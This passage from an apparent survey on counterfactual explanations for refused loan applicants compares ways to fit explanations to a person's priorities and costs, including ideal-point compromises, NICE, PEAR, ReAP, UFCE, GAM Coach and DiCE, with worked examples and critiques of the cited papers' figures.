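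Stefanowski also concedes that the user could look at the whole Pareto front if it is fairly small, and reserves the ideal point for cases where too many candidates remain. This concession was not in the earlier paper. In the 2024 benchmark, the front held about eight candidates per person on Adult and Compas, and about twelve on Fico.

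## Choosing a generation method by the measures a person cares about

The ideal point is a rule for lenders who don't know what an applicant values. A rival view is that lenders should ask the applicant, or an organisation acting for them, which measures matter, and then use the generation method that does best on those. Different methods lead on different measures, so most priorities have a suitable method. Furman and colleagues recommend choosing by the requirements of the application.

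### NICE's versions

NICE, the method by Brughmans and colleagues, is the simplest form of this idea. Three of its four versions copy feature values one at a time from the nearest real person who got the other decision, and differ only in which feature they copy next. Suppose that copying a feature moves the model's score towards approval by $\Delta s$, adds $\Delta d$ to the distance from the original application, and lowers the autoencoder's error by $\Delta e$. Each version copies the feature with the highest reward:

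$$R_{\text{sparsity}}=\Delta s,\qquad R_{\text{proximity}}=\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta d},\qquad R_{\text{plausibility}}=\Delta s\cdot\Delta e$$

The fourth version copies everything and so returns the real person.

For example, consider an applicant who scores −0.4 when the model approves anyone above 0. Copying the neighbour's occupation would add 0.5 to the score and 1 to the distance. Copying the neighbour's income, which is $8,000 higher, would add 0.3 to the score and 0.10 to the distance. Copying the neighbour's loan amount, which is $3,000 lower, would add 0.2 and 0.10. The sparsity version copies only the occupation, which raises the score to 0.1. The proximity version copies the income first, because it adds the most score per unit of distance, and then the loan amount, because the score is still below 0. It makes two changes instead of one, but at a fifth of the distance.

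These two versions often give the same explanation. With a neural network as the classifier, their average ranks on proximity were 1.86 and 1.72, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The plausibility version does less well on plausibility than the version that optimises nothing, which returns a real person from the data. The two are nearly level on the autoencoder's error, which the plausibility version tries to lower, but the real person did significantly better on every other plausibility score that Brughmans and colleagues tried. The reward formula may be part of the reason. If copying a feature lowers the score and raises the error, both factors in the formula are negative and their product is positive, so a step that is bad in both ways can get a good reward.

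Brughmans and colleagues built the versions to meet different users' requirements, but they leave the question of which version suits which application to future user studies.

### 136 simulated users

To see how a compromise would fare with people who have definite priorities, Stępka and colleagues simulated such people. Each simulated user judges a counterfactual by a utility, a weighted sum of its proximity, feasibility (their name for plausibility) and discriminative power. Written as a cost, so that lower is better, this is

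$$\text{cost}(x')=w_p\cdot\text{distance}+w_f\cdot\text{implausibility}+w_d\cdot(1-\text{discriminative power})$$

The paper's formula adds distance and implausibility to a utility that users maximise, so remote and unrealistic counterfactuals would score higher. The results only make sense if both terms are subtracted instead.

Since the three weights add up to 1, each user is a point in a triangle. A user at a corner cares about a single measure, one halfway along an edge cares equally about two and ignores the third, and one at the centre cares equally about all three. Stępka and colleagues spread 136 points evenly over the triangle and worked out which method each user would prefer. The Manhattan version of the ideal point represented the compromise. (The paper gives the step between weights as 1/16, but that would make 153 points. A step of 1/15 makes 136.)

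On the Adult data, the compromise won under about 85% of the weightings. It lost only near the corners: to CADEX among users who cared almost exclusively about proximity, to FACE for feasibility, and to FIMAP for discriminative power. German Credit and Compas gave similar pictures. These are the average scores on Adult:

| Choice of counterfactual | Distance | Implausibility | Discriminative power |
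|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise (Manhattan) | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| CADEX | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| FACE | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| FIMAP | 2.12 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The FACE figures come from the row labelled ActionableRecourse. The row labelled FACE has an implausibility of 0.90, so FACE's win on feasibility is further evidence that the labels are mixed up. FIMAP's win is harder to explain, because the compromise beats it on all three measures and no weighting of these averages could make FIMAP the best choice. Either the chart or the table must be wrong about FIMAP.

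The exception was Fico, where FACE won in a large part of the triangle because it beat the compromise on implausibility (0.82 against 1.51) and discriminative power (0.70 against 0.60). But only 3% of its counterfactuals were actionable. The other 97% changed the external risk estimate, an outside assessment of the applicant that the researchers had marked as unchangeable. Stępka and colleagues say this is not a failure of their procedure, because it discards such candidates before choosing. That is fair, but many users who follow the chart would still pick a method that almost never helps them. It is therefore worth checking how many of a method's suggestions pass the filters before choosing it by its scores.

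### How much of the 85% is built in

The compromise can hardly be beaten at the centre of the triangle, where users weight the measures equally, because its Manhattan version picks what those users would pick from the filtered pool of all nine methods. Users with nearly equal weights will mostly agree with that choice. We can learn from the simulation only how far the lead extends from the centre.

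The choice between CADEX and the compromise depends heavily on how the measures are scaled. Adult has 11 features, so the largest possible distance is 11, and CADEX's lead of 0.82 on distance shrinks to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale that Stępka and colleagues use. The compromise's lead on discriminative power stays at 0.77 because that measure already runs from 0 to 1. A user who ignores plausibility would prefer CADEX only if they cared more than ten times as much about distance as about discriminative power.

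The compromise wins under 116 of the 136 weightings, or 85%, when they are applied to the average scores with both distances divided by 11. This matches the paper. With the distances on their original scale, it wins under only 66 against CADEX and FACE, or 49%. Neither scale is the right one. Hardly any counterfactual comes near a distance of 11, so dividing by 11 makes real differences in distance look small. A simulated user who gives proximity and discriminative power the same weight is then in effect judging mostly by discriminative power.

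The comparison is also uneven, because the compromise draws on all nine methods while a user with a stated priority gets only one. A lender who knew a user's weights could apply them to the same filtered pool and pick the candidate that scores best, and no other candidate in the pool, including the compromise, would suit that user better. There is therefore little reason to use known weights to choose a method. In the invented loan example, where users choose among five candidates rather than among methods, the compromise D wins under only 11 of the 136 weightings. That 8% is meaningless as an estimate because the figures are invented, but they do show that a compromise can beat most single methods and still be few people's favourite candidate.

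The share of weightings for which a method wins does not show what share of people it would suit best, because Stępka and colleagues had no data on where real users would fall and so spread the points evenly. If every applicant cared about only one measure, they would all be at the corners of the chart, where the compromise loses on Adult, but if they all cared about the three measures roughly equally, it would win every time.

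The triangle may not represent real users' preferences. A weighted sum lets a gain on one measure make up for a loss on another, so it can't describe an applicant who rejects any counterfactual with more than two changes, however realistic. The simulation also leaves out sparsity, so none of the 136 simulated users mainly wants few changes.

### Can people state their weights?

All this assumes that users can put numbers on their priorities, which Stępka and colleagues doubt. NICE's users don't need to, because they can look at the results of the three optimised versions and pick the one they like. In that case, the measures only determine which explanations they can choose from.

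An organisation could state the priorities instead. *Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) describes AutoXAI, a system that works this way. In the paper's example, a data scientist works out what a physician needs from explanations of a model's predictions. The explanations should be faithful to the model because the stakes are high, stable because blood measurements are noisy, and short because the physician is busy. The data scientist can give each quality a weight, and AutoXAI then tunes the available methods and ranks them by their weighted scores.

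LIME and SHAP, the methods in this example, estimate how much each feature influenced a prediction and don't produce counterfactuals, but a lender could use the same procedure to choose between CADEX and FACE. Alice understands the measures, which removes one difficulty, but she has to guess what weights would suit Bob. He can at least tell her if the explanations don't help him, whereas a refused applicant usually has no contact at the bank to tell.

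### Inferring weights from choices

People can also reveal their weights without stating them. Market researchers show people pairs of products and calculate from their choices how much each attribute matters. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to explanations for loan decisions and targeted advertisements, in two studies with 216 and 960 respondents. Respondents generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three, except for the refusal of a small loan, where the difference was not significant.

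This is a reason not to assume that everyone wants sparse explanations, but it is little evidence about sparsity in counterfactuals. Each pair compared a counterfactual with a ranking of the features behind the decision, and people can accept a list of six reasons more easily than a list of six things to change. Respondents also chose on behalf of a fictional consumer. Each person made only six choices in each setting, so the estimates for any individual depend heavily on what other people chose.

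Ratings are another possible source of weights. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether people could act on the suggestions) and trust that the changes would bring the desired outcome. A lender couldn't use these results directly to choose a method, because both qualities are human judgements, not computed measures. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses choices between actual counterfactuals, but only to learn feature costs.

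The best evidence that a computer can learn how much weight a person gives each quality of an explanation comes from logic puzzles, not counterfactuals. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of single steps in a Sudoku, such as why a certain cell must contain a 6. Each explanation cites some of the filled-in cells and some of the rules. In one example, the 6 follows from either eight cells and one rule or four cells and three rules. The researchers consider the first explanation easier to follow even though it is longer, so choosing the shortest explanation would give the person the harder one.

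Their system scores each explanation by a weighted sum of such counts, with lower totals better. It shows the user two explanations, asks which is better, and updates the weights:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\eta\,(\phi^{-}-\phi^{+})$$

Here $\phi^{+}$ contains the scores of the chosen explanation, $\phi^{-}$ contains those of the rejected one, and $\eta$ sets how much one answer changes the weights. A measure gains weight if the rejected explanation scored worse on it.

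The same rule would work on the five loan candidates. With equal weights, B ranks first. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2 and an applicant prefers C to A. The weight on distance falls from 0.33 to 0.19, while the weight on the number of changes rises to 0.35 and the weight on implausibility to 0.46, which puts D narrowly ahead of B. If the applicant also prefers C to D, the weight on implausibility rises to 0.52 and C ranks first. In this example, two comparisons are enough to identify the candidate that suits someone who cares mostly about realism, and the applicant is never asked about realism directly.

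Foschini and colleagues improved on an earlier version of this procedure. Their system never shows a pair in which one explanation dominates the other, since the user's choice would be obvious and add no information. It concentrates on qualities that seem important to the user or that earlier questions rarely covered. It also rescales the scores for each pair, because the usual rescaling gave much worse results. In tests with simulated users who answered wrongly 10% of the time, these changes together cut the average loss from imperfectly learned weights by about 80%.

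Thirty people then tried the system on Sudokus. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, they compared explanations based on their learned weights with the smallest possible explanations for each of the 56 steps of a new puzzle.

| Questions answered | Preferred the learned explanation | Preferred the smallest | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 22.6% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 18.5% |
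| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% |

With thirty answers, the system did much better than a fixed preference for short explanations, but with ten it did worse than not asking at all. A lender who asked each applicant only a few questions might therefore do more harm than good. However, the system was compared only with choosing the smallest explanation, which is equivalent to always using the sparsest counterfactual. A balanced default might have been harder to beat. The system also assumes that preferences are linear and don't change from one puzzle to the next.

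Each participant judged about 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes, mostly to test the system. At that pace, 30 questions take three to seven minutes. Comparing two loan counterfactuals would probably take longer, because they involve a person's own income and plans.

A bigger obstacle is that most applicants need only one explanation. In the Sudoku study, the learned weights were useful over dozens of later steps. On Adult, the Pareto front holds about eight candidates, so there are only 28 possible pairs, fewer than the 30 questions. Seven comparisons would find the applicant's favourite directly, without any weights. Learning weights makes more sense for people who see explanations regularly, such as loan officers or the customs inspectors whom Brughmans and colleagues had in mind when they designed NICE.

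## Fitting the explanation to each person's own costs

Learning how much someone cares about closeness or realism doesn't help if the distance itself is wrong for them. For example, the applicant on a fixed salary has costs of 5 for income and 1 for the loan amount, while the van buyer, who needs the whole sum, has costs of 1 and 4. The table includes the $8,000 raise, the $6,000 smaller loan, and a compromise that makes half of each change. It also shows the average of the two applicants' costs.

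| Candidate | Plain distance | Fixed salary | Buying a van | Average of their costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 raise | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| $6,000 smaller loan | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| $4,000 raise and $3,000 smaller loan | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The plain distance ranks the raise first, which is wrong for the salaried applicant. A lender that surveyed its customers and used their average costs would make the same mistake, and the resulting compromise wouldn't be the best choice for either applicant.

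Two people can look the same on a loan application even when one of them would find a recommended change much harder to make. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that advises a refused applicant to cut their monthly expenses. This is sensible advice for most people with that profile, but this applicant has recently fallen ill and has high medical bills. The bank can't infer that from the data, so it has to ask.

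Asking people to state their costs as numbers is unlikely to work. In the table, the raise is better for anyone whose cost for income is less than twice their cost for the loan amount, but few people could say what their ratio is. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, argue that people can easily say whether moving house is easier than earning more, but not how many times easier. The methods below therefore ask people for choices or limits and infer the rest from their answers.

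### Costs from pairwise choices

Knowing which features are harder for a person to change isn't enough to choose a counterfactual. Rawal and Lakkaraju show this with a 28-year-old city resident who has an income of $2,000 and wants to borrow $12,000. One suggestion is to ask for $10,000 and wait until the age of 31. The other is to move to a suburb and raise the income to $3,000. Suppose the loan amount is easiest for this person to change, followed by address, income and age. If address and income are almost as easy to change as the loan amount, moving and earning more is the better suggestion. If they are much harder to change than the loan amount, borrowing less and waiting can be better, even though the order of difficulty is the same.

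To get numbers from choices, Rawal and Lakkaraju use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Each feature $f$ has a strength $\beta_f$, which says how easy it is to change. The probability that a person finds $f$ easier to change than $g$, and the cost of $f$, are

$$p_{f>g}=\frac{e^{\beta_f}}{e^{\beta_f}+e^{\beta_g}},\qquad c_f=-\beta_f$$

Suppose the salaried applicant compares various versions of a smaller loan and a higher income ten times, and prefers the smaller loan eight times. The odds are 4 to 1, so the best-fitting gap between the two strengths is ln 4, or 1.39. In ten other comparisons, the applicant prefers a higher income to a new occupation six times, which gives a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the strength of occupation is set at 0, income has a strength of 0.41 and the loan amount 1.79. The model then predicts that the applicant would prefer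 a smaller loan to a new occupation 86% of the time, although they never compared the two.

The costs are the strengths with the sign reversed: 0 for occupation, −0.41 for income and −1.79 for the loan amount. A distance can't use negative costs, so a lender would have to add a constant to all three. The constant doesn't affect the predicted choices between single features, but it affects comparisons between one change and two. If the lender adds 2, a smaller loan and a higher income together cost 1.80, less than the 2 for a new occupation. If it adds 3, they cost 3.80, more than the 3 for a new occupation. The lender can't tell which constant is right from comparisons between single features alone.

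Rawal and Lakkaraju instead compare whole suggestions by pairing each feature in one with each feature in the other and averaging the probabilities that the first is easier to change. This avoids the constant, but adding a second task can make a suggestion look easier. Compared with a new occupation, a higher income alone gets 0.60, while a higher income and a smaller loan together get 0.73, the average of 0.60 and 0.86. Their simulations don't reveal this problem because they only compare suggestions with the same number of changes.

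The model also doesn't account for the size of a change, so a $100 raise has the same cost as a $10,000 one. It also infers how much easier a change is from how consistently people choose it. If the applicant had preferred the smaller loan all ten times, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, even if that change was only slightly easier. A prior, an assumption about which strengths are likely before anyone has answered, prevents such extreme estimates.

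People can also choose between whole suggestions instead of single features. The method then counts each choice as a win for every feature in the chosen suggestion over every feature in the other. Comparing whole suggestions avoids absurd questions, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change. In simulations with 20 features, Rawal and Lakkaraju recovered the strengths from such choices, but they have no proof that this always works.

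Their simulated people answered exactly according to the model. The strengths all lay between 0 and 1, so these people were nearly indifferent between features and would choose the easiest over the hardest at most 73% of the time. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* has since fitted the model to real participants' choices.

In *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), the same two researchers had used the model with comparisons made by experts. This is easier to organise because applicants don't have to answer anything, but it gives everyone the same costs, which would be wrong for at least one of the two applicants in the example.

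### PEAR and the choice of questions

An applicant will answer only a few questions, so it matters which ones they get. PEAR, the system by De Toni and colleagues, chooses each question based on the previous answers. It starts with a probability distribution over possible costs and updates it after each answer. The initial distribution can come from data about other people.

The cost of changing feature $k$ from $s_k$ to $s'_k$ is

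$$C=w_k\,|s'_k-s_k|+\sum_{j}w_{jk}\,s_j$$

The first term is the person's cost for the feature times the size of the change. The second term covers other features that make the change easier or harder. For example, being a manager may make it easier to get a raise. Without the second term, the formula is a weighted distance like the one in the table.

Because of the second term, the total cost depends on the order of the changes. In an example from the paper, two features with weights of 1 and 0.5 must each rise from 1 to 2, and the current value of the first feature is added to the cost of changing the second. The total is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 if the first feature is changed first, and 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 if the second is.

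Each question shows two to four complete plans, and the user picks one. PEAR looks for the set of plans $O$ with the highest expected utility of selection. For a user who always picks the cheapest plan $I$, this is

$$\mathrm{EUS}(O)=-\,\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\min_{I\in O}C(I\mid w)\Big]$$

A good set contains a low-cost option for each kind of person the user might be. Suppose PEAR assigns a probability of one half each to a user having the salaried applicant's costs or the van buyer's. If it had to make a single suggestion now, it would suggest the raise, which has the lowest expected cost in the table, 0.30. The best question, however, would pair the raise with the smaller loan, even though the smaller loan has the highest expected cost of the three options. The user's choice from that pair would cost either 0.20 or 0.10, an average of 0.15, compared with an average of 0.225 if the raise were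 paired with the compromise.

PEAR also allows for mistakes. In its model of noisy choices, the probability that a user picks a plan is proportional to $e^{-\lambda C}$, so users confuse plans with similar costs more often than plans with very different ones. With $\lambda=5$, the salaried applicant would pick the smaller loan 82% of the time and the van buyer 3% of the time. If the user picks the smaller loan, the probability that they have the salaried applicant's costs rises from 50% to 97%. If they pick the raise, the probability that they have the van buyer's costs rises only to 84%, because the salaried applicant would sometimes pick the raise by mistake.

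After each answer, PEAR treats the first step of the chosen plan as done and bases its next question on the user's new situation. This lets it learn whether, say, a new qualification would make a raise easier to get. After the last question, it searches for the plan with the lowest cost, averaged over the cost estimates that remain likely.

De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated users from the Adult data and from GiveMeSomeCredit, a dataset about borrowers, with up to ten questions each. They measured regret, which is how much more a person's plan costs them than the best plan they could have had. On their scale, 1 is the regret of the plan PEAR would suggest before any questions, based on average costs, and 0 is the ideal. The figures after ten questions were:

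| Users and questions | Adult | GiveMeSomeCredit |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, four plans per question | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Some mistakes, two plans per question | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Even in the harder setting, ten answers removed more than half of the avoidable cost. But the mistakes were random, and real people may also err in consistent ways, such as underestimating how hard it is to get a degree. Reading four plans is also more work than reading two. PEAR's final plans contain about three changes on average, so if the plans in the questions are of similar length, a user answering ten questions with four plans each would have to consider more than a hundred changes.

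Real people may need more questions than simulated ones. In the Sudoku study by Foschini and colleagues, weights learned from ten answers were worse than a fixed rule. PEAR has the advantage of starting from an average instead of from nothing, but its test was also favorable, because its starting distribution had the same mathematical form as the one the researchers drew the simulated users' costs from. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real users would answer the question. They think such a test would be difficult to arrange, because participants would have to feel that a machine had treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives.

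### Ruling out costs that don't fit the answers

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, do without probabilities. Their method, ReAP, keeps the set of all costs that are consistent with the answers so far and shrinks it with every question. The cost of moving from $x$ to $x'$ is

$$C_A(x,x')=(x'-x)^{\top}A\,(x'-x)$$

where $A$ is a matrix of numbers belonging to the person. The entries on its diagonal are the costs of the individual features, and the others say whether changing two features together is easier or harder than changing them separately.

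In the simple case, only the diagonal matters, with $a$ for income and $b$ for the loan amount. The formula squares the changes, so the $8,000 raise costs $0.01a$ and the $6,000 smaller loan costs $0.04b$. If an applicant prefers the smaller loan, $a$ must be at least four times $b$. If they then prefer the raise to a $9,000 smaller loan, which costs $0.09b$, $a$ can be at most nine times $b$. A third question about a reduction between $6,000 and $9,000 would narrow the range further.

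With more features, ReAP finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the remaining set and chooses a question that splits the set as close to this centre as possible. Either answer should then rule out a large part of the set. To save time, it considers only questions that compare plans with nearly the same currently estimated cost, since the answer to any other question would be easy to guess. These questions are informative but hard to answer, because people are most likely to be inconsistent about options that seem equally good to them.

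Inconsistent answers are a serious problem for this approach. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the set of costs that fit those answers may be empty. ReAP can allow a share of the answers to be wrong, but Nguyen and colleagues note that standard software can't solve the resulting optimisation problem. They also allow a small margin of error in every answer.

After the questions, one version of ReAP chooses the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, considering only costs that the person's answers haven't ruled out. This cautious rule is similar to choosing a compromise by its largest gap to the ideal point.

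It is less clear that choosing the questions carefully makes much difference. Nguyen and colleagues measured how highly simulated users would rank the plans that ReAP identified as best for them, where 0 is the best rank. On the German Credit data, the rank improved from 0.13 to 0.07 over ten chosen questions and from 0.26 to 0.15 over ten random ones. They conclude that the chosen questions work better. But the two strategies should have had the same score before any questions were asked, and their scores improved by about the same proportion. On the other two datasets in this comparison, the random questions produced the larger proportional improvement.

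PEAR and ReAP also define cost differently. Doubling the size of an increase makes it twice as hard in PEAR's formula and four times as hard in ReAP's. ReAP therefore tends to favour several small changes over one large one. Neither formula can represent a threshold, such as that of an applicant who could easily work five more hours a week but couldn't work ten because of childcare.

Each team tested its system on users whose costs didn't match its formula. De Toni and colleagues removed all the links between features from PEAR's formula, although the simulated users' costs still depended on them. The average cost of the plans rose from 147 to 173 on Adult and from 100 to 107 on GiveMeSomeCredit, so the links are useful but PEAR still works without them. Nguyen and colleagues tested ReAP and PEAR on users whose true cost was the plain sum of the changes. After ten questions, ReAP's plans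 had about the same cost as PEAR's on Adult (1.76 against 1.78) and a lower cost on GiveMeSomeCredit (0.81 against 0.96). This is a good result for ReAP, because PEAR's formula can represent such a cost exactly and ReAP's can't. However, Nguyen and colleagues had to write their own version of PEAR for the comparison.

### Is an average good enough?

If most people find roughly the same things difficult, a lender could measure average costs once instead of questioning each person. PEAR's regret figures are the most direct evidence against relying on averages, because they compare average costs with personal costs using the same search procedure. But they show only what share of the avoidable cost the questions removed, and the total avoidable cost could be small.

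The total costs are more informative. De Toni and colleagues compared PEAR with several methods that knew only the average. This table shows the average cost of the plans by the users' true costs, and in brackets the share of users for whom the method found a plan:

| Method | Adult | GiveMeSomeCredit |
|---|---|---|
| PEAR, ten questions, some mistakes | 147 (100%) | 100 (89%) |
| CSCF, average costs | 154 (78%) | 101 (57%) |
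| FARE, average costs | 286 (90%) | 162 (86%) |

The average cost of PEAR's plans was 49% lower than that of FARE's on Adult and 38% lower on GiveMeSomeCredit. For the people the model scored lowest, who need the largest changes, the reductions were 31% and 18%. Part of the difference is unrelated to personal costs, because FARE looks for short plans rather than low-cost ones. CSCF does take costs into account, and its plans had only slightly higher costs than PEAR's. But it found no plan for many users, and those were probably the difficult cases, which would have raised its average.

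The one clear exception was the decision tree classifier on Adult, where FARE beat PEAR with an average cost of 142 against 168 and found plans for more people (94% against 88%). Evidently, a better search can help more than better knowledge of the person. The paper's text names CSCF as the winner in this case, but its results table shows FARE.

ReAP's results suggest a smaller reduction in cost. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with FACE, which gives every feature the same weight. Equal weights are also the population average in their simulation, because they drew each person's costs at random without favouring any feature. After five questions, the costs of ReAP's plans were between 3% (Adult) and 32% (Bank) lower than those of FACE's on six of seven real datasets, and 7% higher on the other, GiveMeSomeCredit.

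These percentages would not carry over to a real bank, because the researchers chose how much the simulated people differ, and asking people about their costs helps more when they differ more. The simulations show that a few answers can recover much of what is lost by using average costs, but they don't show how much is lost among real applicants.

An average can also suit most people but give poor advice every time to a small group with unusual costs, such as people with a chronic illness, because the group hardly affects it. De Toni and colleagues warn that PEAR has a similar problem, since its starting distribution may not describe such groups well. However, PEAR can correct this with more questions. In *INSPIRE*, Yadav et al. (2024) choose a set of suggestions to suit many possible costs, which avoids both the questions and the single average.

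### Limits that people state themselves

People who can't put a number on their costs may still know what they can't do. The salaried applicant could tell the bank that their income is fixed, and the van buyer could say the same of the loan amount. In the example, one such statement from each person is enough to rule out the wrong suggestion.

*Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, by Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, presents a method in which the user lists the features they are willing to change and gives a range for each, such as an income of no more than $10,000. UFCE then searches within these ranges, near real people who got the better decision. Its three versions change one, two or three features. When UFCE changes more than one, it starts with pairs of features that strongly predict each other in the data, and it predicts a suitable value for the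 second feature from the rest of the profile so that the changes fit together.

Suffian and colleagues simulated users with five levels of strictness and tested 50 loan cases at each level. The strictest users let each numerical feature rise by 20% of its median absolute deviation, and the most flexible by 100%. The table shows how often the suggestion was valid, realistic and acceptable to the user. It includes results for DiCE with and without the user's limits.

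| Allowed increase | UFCE, three changes | DiCE with the limits | DiCE without the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 8% |
| 60% | 88% | 40% | 12% |
| 100% | 96% | 56% | 16% |

The two DiCE columns are the best evidence here for asking users about their limits, because they differ only in the information about the user. Across all five levels, giving DiCE the user's limits raised its success rate from 13% to 43%. Without them, 83% of its suggestions were realistic for the population, but few were acceptable to the user.

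The first row also shows the drawback of strict limits, since even the best version of UFCE found nothing suitable for 40% of the users with the strictest limits. A range only separates possible changes from impossible ones, so an applicant who rules out moving house may never learn that moving two streets away would have got them the loan. The test reveals little about differences between people, because all the simulated users at one level had the same limits. Suffian and colleagues included no tests with people in this paper, so it doesn't show whether acceptable suggestions also improve understanding or trust.

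*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) lets users specify how difficult each feature would be to change, as well as set limits on which values they would accept and how many changes they would make. Limiting the number of changes is useful for someone who mainly wants few of them.

GAM Coach works on generalised additive models, whose score is a sum of separate contributions from the features and from some pairs of features. The system divides each feature into intervals and calculates the distance of a move to each interval and how much the move would add to the score. It then chooses at most one new interval per feature so that the score reaches the approval threshold with the smallest total distance. This is an integer linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves well, and it is easy to add a user's limits to it. But a bank with another type of model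 would need a different search.

In a study with 41 crowdworkers, Wang and colleagues found that participants preferred personalised plans to generic ones. Unlike the simulations, the study asked real people what they preferred, but the loan they were applying for was fictional. People may also like a plan better because they helped to make it. By trying out different values, participants could discover counterintuitive patterns in the model, which often puzzled them.

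People rarely know all their limits in advance. Someone may realise that they don't want to change jobs only after seeing a suggestion to do so. *UGCE* (Fragkathoulas and Pitoura, 2025) therefore lets users revise their limits after each suggestion. They can keep a feature fixed, give a range for it, or allow it to change in only one direction.

UGCE uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and improves it by combining and altering the best ones. When the user adds a limit, UGCE repairs the candidates that violate it, keeps the others and continues the search instead of starting again. UGCE was consistently the fastest method in its paper's tests. DiCE needed more than 22 hours on one dataset, but that covered about 20,000 people, at roughly four seconds each, which most applicants would tolerate. On Compas, DiCE hadn't finished 550 people after 24 hours, which is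 more than two and a half minutes each and too slow for a conversation.

Fragkathoulas and Pitoura's experiments measured computing time and search quality, not whether people end up with better suggestions. UGCE ranks the candidates within the user's limits by a distance whose weights come from the data, not the user.

### Guided questions or free exploration

How people state their preferences may matter as much as the algorithm. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared two interfaces in a pilot study. The guided interface, based on ideas from PEAR, shows one plan at a time. The user rates it from "Terrible" to "Great", says how achievable each change is, then accepts the plan or asks for another. The exploratory interface, modelled on GAM Coach, can show several plans at once and lets users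 set limits on any feature, but it doesn't learn from what they do.

Twelve university students used both interfaces, in random order, to overturn the refusal of a fictional loan. They then rated each interface from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as efficiency and attractiveness. None of the differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people.

The comments are more useful than the scores. One participant said that the exploratory interface allowed more detailed preferences but "took too much time and confused me". Others found it more exciting because it offered more plans and more control. Yet none of them tried many changes of their own. Esfahani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that people can explore while the system guides them towards a solution.

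They also report that people who spent longer on the guided interface tended to find it clearer (a correlation of 0.73), while those who spent longer on the exploratory interface tended slightly to find it less clear (−0.32). With twelve participants, the weaker correlation could easily be chance. A correlation between time and attractiveness is printed as 2.6, which is impossible because correlations can't exceed 1.

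The study can't show whether guided questions find the right costs. To make sure the model would refuse the loan, the researchers had participants play fictional characters, a different one for each interface. A student playing a character can only guess how hard that character would find it to earn more or borrow less, so there were no real costs for the system to learn.

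## Offering several explanations and letting the person choose

A lender can avoid asking applicants about their preferences by showing them several counterfactuals and letting them pick one. In their paper on the R package, Dandl and colleagues argue that a set is more useful than a single counterfactual because it is more likely to contain one that satisfies preferences the user never stated. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) object that a counterfactual that compromises between conflicting qualities may satisfy each of them only a little.

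### Only one option has to suit

Suppose that two kinds of applicant are equally common, and that three options cost them the following amounts of effort.

| Option | First applicant | Second applicant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the lender can show only one option, it should show R, the compromise, which has an expected cost of 4. If it can show two, it should show P and Q, because each applicant can then pick the option that costs them 1, which makes the expected cost 1. Pairing R with either P or Q gives an expected cost of 2.5. A lender that starts with R because it is the best single explanation, then adds another, therefore misses the best pair.

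Sometimes the best pair includes the compromise, R. If there is a third, equally common kind of applicant, for whom P and Q each cost 9 and R costs 4, the best pair that includes R has an expected cost of 3, compared with 3.67 for P and Q. If the lender can show three options, it should show all of them.

A menu also relies on people choosing well. If applicants shown P and Q pick the wrong one with probability $e$, their expected cost is $1+8e$. When $e$ is above 3/8, this exceeds 4, and they would be better off with the compromise alone. If everyone found P easiest, adding a second option would not lower anyone's expected cost.

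The same reasoning applies to weights on measures. Among the five loan candidates from earlier, a lender could leave out the compromise D and show A, B and C, which are the best on distance, number of changes and realism respectively. An applicant who judges by a weighted sum of the measures would lose at most 0.06 by not seeing D, compared with up to 0.35 by seeing only D.

### DiCE's diversity term

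DiCE searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. For a set of $n$ counterfactuals $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x'_i)+\frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d(x,x'_i)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(x'_i,x'_j)}$$

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't clear the threshold for the desired decision by at least a small margin, and the second penalises distance from the applicant. The third rewards diversity, measured by the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals.

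For two counterfactuals at distance $d$ from each other, the determinant is $1-1/(1+d)^2$. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so moving them further apart soon increases it only slightly. In a larger set, the determinant is 0 if any two counterfactuals are identical.

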